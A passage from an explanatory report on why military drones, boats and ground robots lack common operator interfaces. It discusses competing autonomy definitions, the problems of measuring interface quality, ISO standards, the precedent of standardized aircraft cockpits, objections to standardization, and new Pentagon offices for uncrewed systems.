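NATO ratified its message standard despite these divisions, but ratification gives nobody the power to enforce it. Separate buying therefore better explains why forces don't follow existing standards than why nobody has written one for screens. It explains least within a single army. The US Army controlled the whole design of its Universal Ground Control Station and still fielded it with separate controls for the radar and the camera.

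### No shared vocabulary for autonomy

A rule that every display must show how autonomous a machine is would need agreed terms for degrees of autonomy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes how widely the existing terms differ. The Pentagon sorts weapons into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous. Academics usually ask whether a person is "in the loop", meaning the weapon needs the person's decision, or "on the loop", meaning the person watches and can intervene. Others mix these terms with phrases such as "meaningful human control", which may describe either what a weapon can do or what a policy allows.

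The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius attack drone as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator "in the loop". Someone who designed a control station from the marketing label might provide a button to abort an attack but none to approve one.

Yamada and Schaefer report similar confusion among suppliers. Some use "autonomy" for software that helps an operator, while others reserve it for machines that need no operator, and salespeople apply the word to advanced autopilots. Yamada and Schaefer warn that if the Pentagon doesn't set a common language, marketers will. The two work for Booz Allen and Shield AI, which sell to the Pentagon, and acknowledge their commercial interest. Just Security makes a similar complaint about contractors.

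At the UN talks, disagreement over how to define autonomous weapons has helped delay common rules for more than a decade. Some of the vague wording is deliberate. In 2016 the US delegation said it had left "appropriate levels of human judgment" flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances.

The dispute over how to define autonomy explains much of the loose wording in weapons policy but little of the gap in interfaces. The soldier at the river needs to know whether the boat will stay in place, drift or go home, not whether it counts as semi-autonomous. NATO's messages have separate codes for loitering, landing and ending a flight, and engineers agreed on those without settling what autonomy is. It would be far easier to agree on a short list of words for what machines do when they stop or lose their link than on a definition of autonomy.

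### No agreed measure of a good interface

A committee choosing between two screen designs needs a way to tell which is better. Without one, supporters of each design can keep defending it, and the committee may settle for vague wording or no standard. Messages are much easier to judge because a program can check whether they have the right fields in the right order, and the US Army gives manufacturers programs that do this. Judging a screen design requires soldiers, time and a decision about what to measure.

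The design an experiment favours can depend on what it measures. In one experiment, showing uncertainty improved performance but seemed to make the display less usable, so two committee members could cite the same experiment to support different designs.

Small trials can also approve a poor interface by chance. If a standard requires nine in ten soldiers to pass a test, a screen with which only three quarters of all soldiers could pass still has a 24 per cent chance of meeting the standard in a trial of ten soldiers. With fifty soldiers, the chance falls below 1 per cent. The FleetScape study and the trial of new designs for the Army's universal station each had no more than ten participants.

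The Pentagon now has fewer people to oversee larger trials. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, cut the independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30 in 2025. This office examined the Gray Eagle's controls. According to government auditors, it oversees only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast purchasing routes.

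Of the seven explanations, the lack of a measure best accounts for why governments agreed on messages but not on screens. It doesn't justify every gap, because some choices need no ranking. If two safe meanings of "stop" are equally good, choosing either one for a given type of machine is better than letting makers use both. The lack of a measure also results partly from how armed forces buy equipment, since no programme office has had much reason to pay for a test that would mostly help other offices.

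### Standards written for tools

Specialists at ISO, the international standards body, argue that the usual rules for human-system interaction suit tools, which respond when somebody uses them. An autonomous machine also acts by itself, may learn, and affects people who never touch its controls. On this view, people drafting a military standard had no suitable civilian one to borrow.

In his slides *Evolution of Human Factors standards*, Earthy, who chairs ISO's subcommittee on human-system interaction, wants designers to take account of machines that learn and of people who are affected without being users. He also asks who the user of such technology is. He would put the rules on acceptable delay, and on who may decide or override, in a performance standard that authorities might make compulsory. The US weapons directive contains similar performance requirements but sets no thresholds for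 them.

ISO has been slow to turn these ideas into rules. Part 810 of its *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020) covers robots and autonomous systems in 51 pages, but it is a technical report, which informs designers without binding them. Part 812 is to be a full standard, and the committee's comment period on a draft closed in August 2025. According to the draft's entry in ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*, it will cover the effects on users when several systems behave in conflicting ways in the same circumstances. Three machines that respond differently to the same jammer would fit that description. According to ISO's *Artificial intelligence*, a different committee is drafting requirements for organizations that use teams of people and machines.

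The older standards are more suitable than this argument implies. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) describes the subcommittee's principles as applying to all interactive systems, whatever their setting or technology. Basic principles such as clear feedback and consistent controls would have helped the Predator B crew near Nogales.

The explanation therefore accounts for little of the trouble with today's controllers. It will matter more for orchestrators, which determine much of what an order means, because rules about buttons and menus barely cover how much a machine may decide for its user.

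### The precedent of aircraft cockpits

Pilots once had similar trouble with cockpits. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists with the US Army's air arm, analysed 460 errors pilots had made with cockpit controls. In about half, the pilot had confused one control with another, for example by raising the wheels instead of the flaps.

On the B-25 bomber, three sets of engine levers stood in the order throttle, propeller, mixture. On the C-47 transport the order was propeller, throttle, mixture, and on the C-82 it was mixture, throttle, propeller. A pilot who changed aircraft and reached for the throttle out of habit could easily move the wrong lever.

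Fitts and Jones recommended putting controls in uniform positions and making them distinguishable by touch. US rules for airliners now require a knob shaped like a wheel for the landing gear and one shaped like a flap for the flaps. These rules removed some of the most dangerous confusions between controls, but they fix only the general shape of each knob, not its exact size, and leave most of the cockpit to the manufacturer. For example, an Airbus pilot steers with a sidestick and a Boeing pilot with a wheel on a column.

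The table compares the conditions that helped with those for military machines now.

| Condition | Aircraft cockpits | Military uncrewed vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| The same people use several designs | Pilots moved between types of aircraft | Still uncommon for small drones, but the aim of most current programmes |
| The machines share dangerous controls | Throttles, landing gear and flaps | Stopping, changing mode and losing the link, though the safe action differs by machine |
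| The shared functions change slowly | Propeller aircraft kept the same basic levers for decades | True of stopping and holding position, but not of ways to give orders |
| Somebody collects operators' errors | Pilots described 460 of them | Little for small drones, whose operators rarely have to report errors |
| An authority can refuse an unsafe design | The military buyer, and later the civil regulator | Possible within one country, but not across an alliance |

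An army could quickly fix the shortage of error reports by asking soldiers who fly cheap quadcopters to describe mistakes they have made or seen. Fitts and Jones collected reports from pilots this way, without waiting for crash investigations, and Hobbs, Cardoza and Null did something similar with drone pilots, mostly those of large aircraft. If many of the soldiers had confused one maker's controls with another's, the army would have the direct evidence for a common design that the accident records lack.

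The authority to refuse a design is much harder to create. An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, so a manufacturer that ignored the rule on cockpit knobs couldn't sell its airliners. No equivalent authority covers military drones across NATO. Cockpit standards also took a long time to develop, and many people died in the meantime. Hobbs and Shively point out that designers learned many of the principles from accidents, an approach known as "tombstone safety".

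### The case against wanting a standard

Some people would object to the idea of a common interface because it may offer only the functions that all the machines share. The 2018 slides from NDIA list this among the challenges: "Interoperability will force a capability reduction". For example, if a ground robot has an arm and a quadcopter does not, a strictly common screen would have no controls for the arm.

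A common interface could also spread a mistake. If a standard included a confusing menu, it could affect a whole army for years, rather than only the units that bought one maker's controller. Shared software creates a similar risk, because one security flaw might let an enemy into every machine. Tucker Taft, a software specialist interviewed by Wilson, worried about the enemy capturing a controller. A captured controller would be more valuable if it could direct drones, robots and boats alike.

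The war in Ukraine gives opponents another argument. Crews there adapt to new jamming within weeks, and a force that needed a committee's approval for every new screen would fall behind. Hegseth drew a similar lesson when he said that the United States needs a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt".

These are good objections to a complete common screen or to one program for every machine, but they are much weaker against a short list of shared meanings. A standard could define "hold" and require every display to show the current mode, while makers could still add controls for the robot's arm and crews could still redesign the rest of the screen every week. Two controllers can give "hold" the same meaning without sharing any software, so the shared definition doesn't create a common security flaw.

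Even a short list of definitions could be wrong. A standard that made every quadcopter land when its soldier said "stop" would be dangerous if the aircraft were above children at a river, and soldiers would carry the habit of using "stop" this way to every new machine. Armed forces should therefore test the definitions with operators before making them compulsory. Forces in which each soldier uses only one kind of machine have little to gain from a standard.

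### A single buyer for uncrewed systems

The biggest change so far came on 29 June 2026, when Hegseth signed an order creating a single manager for the Pentagon's uncrewed systems, who reports to the deputy secretary. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the manager is to "establish and enforce joint technical standards". The manager also decides when programmes within the portfolio may advance and can stop a system from reaching the field, as far as the law allows.

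The soldier's three machines would all fall under this office, which covers small and medium drones, uncrewed boats and ground robots. It also covers the software for autonomy and swarms, and oversees the group behind the orchestrator contest. No earlier US office for common controllers had this combination of powers.

The order deals with connections and speed, though, and sets no requirements for operators' displays. It names standards only for modular software and messages. "Interface design" appears only in a passage on making systems interoperable, where it probably means connections between programs. The manager could still influence operators' displays by setting safety certification standards, for instance by refusing to certify a boat until its maker has shown what happens after a stop order. The manager also sets the conditions for listing products in the Pentagon's drone marketplaces,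 and could require every maker to state how its machine behaves without a link.

The office's effect will depend largely on who directs it and which programmes fall outside its control. Scanlon reports that it cannot direct current major programmes, so the Air Force keeps control of its drones that accompany crewed fighters and the Navy keeps control of the Triton. At the start of July the Pentagon had not named a director, and the deadlines for listing programmes and setting production criteria run from the appointment. Five weeks after the order, the Navy created its own portfolio manager, who is supposed to work with the Pentagon's, but the position also gives the Navy another place to develop its own requirements.

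### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new military command for autonomous systems on 30 September. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is to have "service-like authorities" and to combine procurement with operations. This could correct the split between those who pay for an interface and those who benefit from it, because an organization that both bought the machines and trained the operators would have to deal with the consequences of buying a confusing controller.

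The plan also includes careers for robotics specialists, which could reduce the pressure for a better interface because a specialist can spend months learning five different controllers. Infantry soldiers who fly drones only occasionally can't train for that long, and they would still need a common design most.

The command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operating by 1 October. The organizers are to discuss the command's proposed purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress passes no law, the defence secretary can delegate only the powers he already has. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set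 up its own component of the command. If those components choose their own controllers, the services will still be buying separately. Neither the command nor the portfolio manager can give orders to allies.

### Open interfaces and a dominant supplier

Rules requiring open interfaces would change what a buyer can ask for. An open interface is a published specification for connecting parts of a system, which lets one company supply the drone and another the control software. In 2016 Congress told the Pentagon to use such designs in new major programmes as far as practicable, and Hegseth's order applies the principle to uncrewed systems generally.

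Yamada and Schaefer want the Pentagon to standardize only the layer for messages and tasks and let companies compete above and below it. They compare this with USB, which replaced a confusing variety of ports within a few years. The comparison also shows the limits of their proposal, because USB lets people plug almost any printer into almost any computer but does not standardize the printers' buttons and menus.

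Open connections would make a common controller cheaper, because an army could buy one screen and use it with many machines. They could also lead to more variety, since any company could then offer a new screen for an existing drone. The number of interfaces soldiers ended up with would depend on what their armies bought.

A popular product could become the common interface without any agreement. If enough military units used one company's control software, soldiers would learn it in training, other makers would adapt their machines to it, and a buyer who chose something else would have to pay for retraining. Many small drones came to use the MAVLink message protocol in a similar way, without a treaty.

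Anduril's Lattice is one candidate for a common interface, because the company uses it with both its own drones and the Navy's boats. But no supplier has clearly won, as the Navy has tried another company's software on the same type of boat and the Pentagon expects to choose more than one orchestrator. Some possible winners have influence over future plans. Vincent reports that Palmer Luckey of Anduril and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX entered the orchestrator contest, are to help direct a Pentagon project on the future of warfare.

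A dominant product would probably give soldiers a common screen sooner than a committee could. But it might win because of its price or its drones, even if operators often misunderstood it. Its owner could change the screen with any update and, if it also sold drones, would have a reason to support its rivals' machines less well. Allies might refuse to depend on it. An army could limit these risks by writing its own definitions for stopping, modes and lost links into the contract, so that they stayed the same if the army changed suppliers.
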